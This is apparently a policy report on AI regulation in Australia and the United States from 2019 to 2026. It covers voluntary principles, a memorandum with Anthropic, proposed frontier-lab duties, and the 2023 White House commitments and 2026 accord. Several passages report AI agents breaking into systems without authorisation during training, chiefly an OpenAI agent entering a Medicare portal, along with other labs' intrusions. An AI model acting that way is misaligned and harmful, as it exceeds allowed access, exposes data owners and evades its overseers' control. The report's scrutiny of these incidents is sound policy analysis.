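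The guardrails came to an end on 2 December 2025 with the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), whose safety chapter does not mention them. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported that the government would rely on existing laws instead. The law firm Maddocks took the plan as confirmation that the guardrails would not go ahead, while *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) described the work as paused and said that business had got what it wanted.

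The government argued that Australian law mostly applies whatever technology a company uses, that existing regulators know their own sectors, and that targeted changes can address new harms faster than a general law. It also wanted to give businesses certainty. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced data-centre plans that could grow to more than A$100 billion, and attracting such investment is a main goal of the plan. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI and advise regulators. Ministers set aside A$29.9 million for it, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

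In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, published the same day, legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision out of step with public opinion and with the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China, all of which had rules on specific AI risks. They also doubted that existing law was as strong as the government believed, given the government's backlog of reforms on privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated government decisions. They thought the decision made sense mainly as a way to attract data centres. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, supporters praised the focus on innovation and economic opportunity.

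The government has a fairly strong case that existing law covers the use of AI. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The case is much weaker for training and testing, where the department itself had found gaps a year earlier. The plan's safety chapter contains no explanation of how existing law had since filled them. The plan's one decision about training is that Australia won't create a copyright exception for text and data mining. This keeps Australian authors protected at home, but it is unlikely to stop a lab from training on their work in another country.

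### Looking for changes in conduct

Five companies signed up to test the principles in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*: National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, the telephone company Telstra, Microsoft and a small firm, Flamingo AI. None was a frontier lab, though Microsoft came closest, having invested in OpenAI that July. Volunteers are also a poor test of the principles, because a company is most likely to volunteer if it already does much of what they recommend.

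The Responsible AI Index 2024, a broader survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, found that 78 percent of organisations believed their AI systems fitted the principles, but only 29 percent had put responsible practices in place, according to Allens. The National AI Centre gives the same two figures for the 2025 index, so they can't show whether anything changed. It also reports that 12 percent of organisations were in the index's top category in 2025, up four percentage points from 2024. That may be progress, but the organisations were reporting on themselves, and most of them use AI rather than train it.

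The principles probably had the most effect inside the government. APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles* offers them to public servants as a learning resource, and the Australian Government Architecture, a guide for agencies planning digital systems, also lists them. In 2024 the department said it was putting the principles into practice across all its AI policies. That August, the Digital Transformation Agency issued a policy on responsible use and prepared to pilot an assurance framework, a shared procedure for agencies to assess an AI system's risks. An agency using such a procedure may reject a product or restrict what staff do with it, so the principles could have influenced how agencies used AI.

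Procurement could in theory go further, since a government is a large customer and can require changes to a product as a condition of a contract. No published example appears to show an Australian agency using the principles to get a frontier model changed. None of the evidence from the pilots, the survey or government use concerns how a frontier lab trained, tested, altered or released a model.

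### The McNamara experiment

Principles could work by influencing the engineers who write software. A few months before Data61 released its discussion paper, researchers at North Carolina State University had tested a similar idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

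The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version. The control group read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, drawn mainly from developers' posts in an online forum and from an earlier study, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

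The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. "We were unable to find any effect," Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018). In one dilemma, based on a dispute over self-driving car technology, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive or stay late at work. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, and so did six of the 56 who had not.

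The experiment is informative but narrow. It measured what people said they would do, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. The control group was also told that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies in other fields, of which six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no significant effect. The Australian principles were meant mainly for organisations, and a company might change its procedures because of them even if reading them had no effect on its engineers.

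Nineteen students recognised a dilemma based on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and none of them would have built the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to build it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. But the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion, and ignoring the ACM code or the Australian principles carried no comparable penalty.

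### Cover or groundwork

Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles modelled on medical ethics are much weaker in AI than in medicine. Doctors share an aim with their patients, inherit long-standing professional norms, have tested methods for applying principles and can lose their licence. AI developers lack most of these supports. Luke Munn, a media scholar, went further in a 2022 article on the "uselessness" of AI ethics. He called the principles meaningless because they are too vague, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because they carry no penalties. He also called them a dangerous distraction that uses up money and effort needed elsewhere.

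A further criticism, beyond ineffectiveness, is that companies and governments adopt voluntary principles as cover, to look responsible and put off rules with penalties. Australia's record partly fits this. Clarke had raised the need for regulation in 2019, but the government accepted it only in 2024, and when it withdrew the guardrails it could point to voluntary guidance as its way of promoting responsible practice. But the delay alone doesn't show that the principles caused it. Few governments were ready to pass AI laws in 2019, and Australia might have waited just as long without the principles.

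Defenders reply that principles prepare for later laws by settling what those laws should aim at and giving companies time to adjust. In 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the principles as guidance for "the intent of regulatory design", and the contestability principle reappears almost word for word as the seventh guardrail. Munn was among the thirteen academics who supported stronger regulation that year, so he objected more to stopping at principles than to the values in them.

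This defence has two weaknesses. First, the guardrails drew so much on European and Canadian texts that officials could probably have written them without the 2019 list. Second, a company that adopted the 2024 standard to prepare for mandatory guardrails lost much of its commercial reason to continue when the government withdrew them.

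## Australia's turn to binding rules in 2026

Australia dropped its ten proposed AI guardrails in December 2025 and began 2026 with guidance for companies and no plan for a general AI law. Over the following months, the government signed a memorandum with one American lab, and an experimental model from another broke into a government website. By November, the government had promised a regulator with the power to penalise frontier labs.

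### The memorandum with Anthropic

On 1 April the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what the two parties intend to do together. Most of the undertakings in the published text are Anthropic's (Australian Government, 2026). The company will hold technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies about new abilities and risks. It will explore expanding in Australia and working with local researchers, including on AI safety. It will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres, and it intends to "take steps towards" sharing the benefits of its infrastructure with local industry and researchers.

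The government promised less. It agreed to work with Anthropic on forecasting how much infrastructure AI will need, and to explore how the company could help the public service adopt AI. It gave Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and remained free to make similar deals with competitors.

The memorandum is not enforceable. It is "not intended to have legal effect" and has no deadlines or penalties. Only two passages come close to affecting a model. The technical exchanges could lead to testing, but Anthropic did not promise to show the institute a model before release or to fix any problems the institute found. A clause about the public service mentions "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", which might mean a change in training. But the clause doesn't define those values or assign anyone to check, and Anthropic could reasonably say its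 models already reflect them.

Besides testing models, the institute was to work with other countries on AI safety and publish research, as the Australian Government (2025) had announced the previous November. These tasks are advisory, much like those of Britain's older institute. They depend on the labs' cooperation, and the memorandum was one way to get it.

### The July framework

The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), from around April, still treated existing law as the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese instead announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that companies would have to follow by law. An Office of AI opened in his department the same day to carry out the plan. According to the Prime Minister's *AI in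 Australia's interests*, federal and state leaders would discuss the plan in August, and the government expected to legislate early in 2027.

The most detailed commitments concerned data centres. Large ones would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when necessary to support the grid, and use water as efficiently as possible. Anthropic had promised in April to follow the government's existing expectations, and the plan would replace such promises with legal duties. Albanese also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

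The release contained much less about the safety of models. It mentioned safety once, in a list of requirements that included energy and water. The government also promised a statement on consumer safety, which six ministers later issued as the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The government claimed its framework for data centres and AI training would be the first any country had put into law. That may be true of the combination, but the European Union already had legal duties for developers of general-purpose models.

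Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026) describes a significant shift from sector-by-sector responses to one mandatory framework. *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, in the Australian computing society's magazine Information Age, reports that Albanese warned against handing national sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies" but said he was still serious about attracting investment from frontier labs. *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) calls the plan a good starting point but finds it unclear how, or how well, the government will carry it out. According to SBS, Greenpeace accused Albanese of "rolling out the red carpet" for data centres that he would not regulate until at least 2027, and environmental groups called for a halt to approvals until then.

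### The Medicare portal incident

Australian officials did not know in July that an AI system had already broken into one of their websites. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

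The direct harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. Albanese said there was no broader compromise of the country's network but called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The breach was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times (2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*).

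OpenAI said that the model was for internal use, that the breach happened during training, and that the model lacked the safeguards on public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Rules about releasing models or about what customers may do with them would not have prevented the breach.

Australia did not learn of the incident for 83 days. OpenAI's security team had a record of it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

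Given these dates, a duty to report an incident at once would have saved about four weeks, or more if OpenAI's team knew before 12 August. California's 15-day limit might not have applied, because this breach may not count as a critical safety incident. The rest of the delay occurred because OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agent had done, and reducing it would have required closer monitoring of training. Australia was also partly at fault, because a warning about a government system remained within one agency for more than a week.

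Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short".

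If those measures do restrain agents during training, they are a real change at a frontier lab, but it is doubtful that Australia helped bring it about. OpenAI's models had also broken into the systems of private companies, most notably Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI begins its account of how it learned of the Australian breach with the Hugging Face incident, so it had reason to tighten its safeguards before the Australian government complained. The task force and the money are specific to Australia and are probably a response to Australian pressure, but neither changes OpenAI's models.

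### The review and the proposed regulator

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of whether Australia's laws, procedures and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency) and Services Australia took part, so some officials were reviewing their own response.

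PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised both OpenAI and the government. It found that OpenAI had been constructive since its first contact, but that the timing and method of its disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident of this kind, and that officials did not consider the wider implications early enough. The reviewers expected more incidents and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones outside Australia. They argued that because the market rewards labs for building capable systems quickly, regulation should reward safety just as strongly.

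On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. The government released only the recommendations that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and has since published the review itself. Accepting them committed the government to fairly little, because several are only to consider something. The third, for example, is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time.

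Albanese announced that legislation would create an AI safety regulator and set standards for every frontier lab operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists requirements for independent evaluation, security controls and rapid incident notification, with significant penalties for companies that fail to comply. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and continuing disclosure of a lab's safety framework.

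| Proposed duty | Where it could change a model | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Allow independent evaluation | Testing, and release if the evaluation must come first | Who evaluates, and whether a bad result can stop a release |
| Maintain security controls through development and deployment | Training, alteration and use | Whether this covers models that a lab trains abroad and never sells |
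| Assess risks and disclose a safety framework | Testing | How much the public sees |
| Notify the government of incidents | Nothing directly, though a report could lead to alteration | The deadline, and what counts as an incident |

The second duty matters most for an accident like the one in June. If the duty applies to a lab's internal training anywhere in the world, OpenAI would have had to control the agent before it got out. If it applies only to models on sale in Australia, the law would not cover the kind of incident that prompted it.

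In early December the government was still writing the legislation. When it made the announcement, it had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), and on 1 December Information Age still expected it in 2027. Criminal liability was also unsettled. The reviewers had proposed criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches and a new offence of failure to prevent harm, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026). A company would commit that offence if it created a model and did not take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. The offence would fill a gap, because hacking laws usually require a person who meant to break in, and OpenAI said nobody had meant to. The proposal also undercuts the government's December 2025 position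 that existing law was mostly enough.

Unions welcomed the new AI safety regulator and regulation. The Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* treats the Medicare breach as proof that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. Unions wanted such protections to be a precondition for any frontier training in Australia. They also pointed out that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts the same day as it expanded its use of AI. The duties in the November announcement would not prevent cuts like these.

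### Why the government changed course

Albanese announced binding standards on 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, so the Medicare incident cannot explain the decision to legislate. The content of the commitments changed after September. In July they were mostly about electricity, water and copyright, while in November they were about how labs build, test and secure their models. Ministers had put safety on the July list and might have reached similar duties eventually. But the requirement to notify the government quickly matches OpenAI's failure so closely that the incident probably led to it, and to much of the urgency.

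Public concern better explains the July promises, though not fully. Australians were already worried in December 2025, when the government dropped the guardrails, so concern alone had not been enough to keep them. But concern had grown since 2024, according to Lowy Institute polls, and the promises addressed specific complaints about data centres and artists' work. Albanese also spoke repeatedly of "social licence", the public acceptance an industry needs to operate. The breach seems to have changed opinion very little, since Lowy's figures from March and November are almost the same.

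Foreign rules probably mattered less. Several other governments had acted before December 2025, and Australia chose not to follow them. Their laws may have made it easier for Australia to act in 2026, because labs already had to do some of what it wanted. The review was also meant to inform Australia's work on common international standards for incident reporting. But Albanese presented Australia as a "first mover", which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was responding to pressure from abroad.

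### Data centres, energy and copyright

The government's main offer to the AI labs is a place to build data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), Australia has promoted its empty land and potential for renewable energy as ideal for them, and OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. Australia also offers the labs customers, though far fewer than the United States or Europe does.

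Officials see these investments as a source of power over the labs. The review's second recommendation is to keep encouraging frontier labs to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage". A lab that has built a data centre in the country cannot move it and will need permits for the next one, so it has more to lose by ignoring the government than a lab with no staff or buildings there. But the investments also give labs leverage over the government. A lab can ask for concessions before it builds, and once it has built, ministers have jobs and tax revenue to protect, which could make them slow to punish it.

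Anthropic lobbied the government for clarity on copyright in exchange for $21.6 billion of investment in Australia, according to SBS. "Clarity" could mean an exemption for AI training or just a workable way to buy licences, and creative groups feared it meant an exemption. Albanese replied in July that artists must control whether AI companies use their work, and at what price, and that "anything less is theft", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. The journalists' union and the bodies that collect music royalties welcomed his reply, but in November an AFP report carried by The Straits Times still described copyright as a major point of contention.

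The dispute is mainly about where training takes place. Copyright law generally applies in the country where the copying happens, so an Australian rule would mostly bind labs that train in Australia. A lab that disliked the rule could train in Texas and still serve customers from a Sydney data centre. The government wants labs to train models in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them, but it also wants to give artists a veto that makes training there more expensive. If a lab bought licences to train in Australia, the government would have changed a model's training data, which it has never done with a list of principles. If the lab trained abroad instead, Australian artists would gain nothing and the country would lose some of the investment.

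The industry also has something to gain from the new rules. In July the government promised faster approvals and simpler compliance checks, and in November it said safety duties would build trust and attract investment. OpenAI offered to help develop "practical approaches" to disclosing incidents, which amounts to support for reporting, though not necessarily for a regulator that can impose penalties.

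### Whether a lab could leave

The proposed duties apply to frontier labs that operate in Australia, so a lab could in principle avoid them by withdrawing. Less drastically, it could keep its newest models out of the country. Australia is a small part of the world market for these companies, and losing it would not threaten their survival.

Leaving Australia would make sense for a lab only if complying cost more than its Australian business was worth. The duties in the November announcement look fairly cheap for large labs, which already do much of what is asked, voluntarily or under California's law. A lab that left over these duties would also give up customers and perhaps a data centre. Criminal liability could change the calculation, as could a rule requiring an Australian evaluator to approve each model before release. Under such a rule, a lab would have to weigh a delayed release in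 Australia, or even worldwide, against the revenue from a mid-sized market. A threat to leave becomes more credible as Australia's demands go further beyond what larger markets already require.

A lab that left Australia could still do harm there. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not serving an Australian customer, and a lab with no Australian business could have the same accident while training a model in another country. Australia might be able to prosecute the lab under a "failure to prevent" offence, but if the lab had no staff or property in Australia, collecting a fine would probably require help from the country where it is based.

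## Voluntary promises by AI companies to the White House, 2023 and 2026

Most frontier labs are American, so the White House can ask nearly all of them for promises in person. Joe Biden's administration obtained eight commitments in 2023, and Donald Trump's obtained a shorter accord on 29 September 2026. Neither set of promises carries penalties. Researchers have checked the companies' record on the 2023 commitments in detail, but the accord's earliest deadline is 31 December 2026.

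### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on how well they had kept their promises.

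| Commitment | Where it could change a model | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have staff and outsiders attack models to find faults ("red-teaming") | Testing | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Testing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks | Release | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report faults | Alteration | 2 | 34% |
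| 5. Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | Alteration | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | Testing | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Nothing directly | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | Nothing directly | 3 | 35% |

The promises covered fewer models than this list suggests. The July text applied only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release a model as good as GPT-4 without the promises applying to it. In September the administration changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's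 executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a passage from the White House text, and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 judgements. They accepted only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and they assessed each company's flagship model for indicators about a particular model. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

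The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with four points (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

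Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which a company selling a model would do anyway. All 16 also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen got all four points for marking AI-made sound and images, but only eight made models that produce either. Anthropic made no such models and got the four points by default. Without them, its score would be 77 percent instead of 80.

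The frontier labs did better than the rest on other indicators. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for every type of risk on the White House's list. They were also the only two that shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Those agreements are the study's best evidence that the government influenced testing. However, they may have resulted from later negotiations with the institute rather than the 2023 promises, since the 2023 text only committed companies to "work toward" sharing information.

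### Model weights, indicator by indicator

The third commitment shows how the scoring worked. The White House asked companies to protect their weights in three ways, and each became an indicator: keep the weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it.

Adobe had published nothing on any of the three, so it scored zero. Amazon earned one point for describing how it secures weights on its cloud service. Wang and colleagues found nothing about insider threats to its Nova models, or about which staff could access the weights. Anthropic earned one point for describing its security measures, including controls that require two people to act together, and another for mentioning an insider risk programme in its safety policy. The policy also discussed tools for managing access, but it didn't specifically say that Anthropic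 used them to restrict access to the weights, so the company missed the third point and scored 67 percent.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for this commitment, 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The introduction lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the detailed table gives it all three points. Either way, the average is the lowest of the eight commitments, partly because several signatories mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

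### Undisclosed compliance and the missing baseline

A zero in the study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A lab that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and it might have a good reason, because a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. The low score on rewards for reporting faults is harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. The eight companies that scored zero there probably had no scheme that clearly covered their AI systems.

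The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders. Her findings largely agree with the study's. This makes it less likely that the labs had done much good work without disclosing it, since they had good reason to tell her about it.

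A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Wang and colleagues didn't score the companies as they were before July 2023, or any company that never signed, so the 53 percent could be a large improvement or none at all. OpenAI, for instance, had published its long account of GPT-4's risks four months before it promised to publish such accounts. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45, even though both groups had at least 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, much of the scoring measured how easy the promises were for each company to make.

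Researchers could establish a rough baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to whatever the companies had published by June 2023, then see which points were new. No published study appears to have done this.

### The accord of September 2026

The second round of promises followed a series of accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with some of them. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI.) He posted the text, two pages including the signatures, on his social media platform.

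Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears in later reports as SpaceX, signed in 2026. All but xAI had also signed in 2023, and xAI had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026. Reports from the day of the 2026 signing list more companies than signed because guests such as Amazon's Jeff Bezos also came to the lunch.

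The accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- Internal controls. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure the model doesn't hack into other systems.
- An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
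- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

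The 2023 red-teaming commitment mainly covered public releases. If the company keeps its word, the controls in the accord's first layer would also apply to a model still in training, like the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal.

### The deadlines

In early October, Trump announced a task force to lead the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

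The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses the date will face no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also publish a roadmap of technical controls by the end of 2026, covering areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Company boards are then to conduct reviews in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

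The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own design. The companies agreed that auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A lab with weak controls could therefore pass the audit if those controls work as designed.

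### The Senate bill blocked the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. Under his bill, a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. These details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

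The 45 days would have affected testing and release at every American lab. No promise in either round is certain to do that. The reporting rule was less strict than it looks, because a 30-day limit might have allowed OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach. OpenAI wrote to Australia 29 days after the date by which its security team had a record of the breach.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections, according to Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

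Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating in haste while competing with China. Still, he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators had been discussing a draft that was in some ways tougher than Warner's. It would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

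### Precise, targeted and verifiable promises

Wang and colleagues concluded that future promises should be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public checking. The accord, which came about a year after their study, improves on the 2023 commitments more in precision and targeting than in openness to public checking.

In 2023 the companies promised things like "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and nobody specified how much red-teaming was enough. The accord is more precise about who has to do what, so it will be clear on 31 December whether a company has an outside auditor. It is much less precise about the work itself. The task force and the companies still have to settle what an auditor must be allowed to see and what counts as a failure, and the January standards may or may not answer those questions.

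The accord is also better targeted. The 2023 promises were essentially the same for OpenAI as for Salesforce, which sells business software. The 2026 accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and most of the six signatories do little else in AI. The exception is Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company but also trains models. All six signatories have to build the same four layers.

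The accord is weakest on public checking. Outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had suggested that each company publish a report about six months after signing, explaining what it had done and what it had changed because of its promises. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027, but none of the deadlines set in December is for such a report. Without one, the public has to rely on what companies choose to claim, which went badly after 2023. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find faults, but never specified that its reward scheme covered its AI systems.

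Even a company that meets every deadline may not have changed much. All five accord signatories that Wang and colleagues scored were already using outside red-teamers by the end of 2024. The new contracts could still add something, because auditing a company's controls differs from attacking its model. A lab delaying a release or altering a model because an auditor objected would be better evidence of influence, though the labs' own accidents might be part of the reason.

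### The argument over self-policing

Trump defended the accord mostly by praising the people who signed it. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also compared the document to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

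A better argument for the accord is that the companies could start on it at once, whereas the Senate had been unable to agree on a bill. Wang and colleagues are not enthusiastic about voluntary promises, but they accept that such promises let companies try out different methods and pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits. That is useful when nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier lab. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw the meeting as a way to start the process, with the industry working out which rules it could operate under and perhaps some form of certification. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called the accord "a start".

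Critics mainly doubt that the companies will restrain themselves when it costs them money. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would do so at the expense of their share price. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would put off its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. That is some evidence against Schatz's doubt, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In a commentary summarised in *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), Newsweek objected that morality is a poor basis for regulating the technology and is not what people first associate with American boardrooms.

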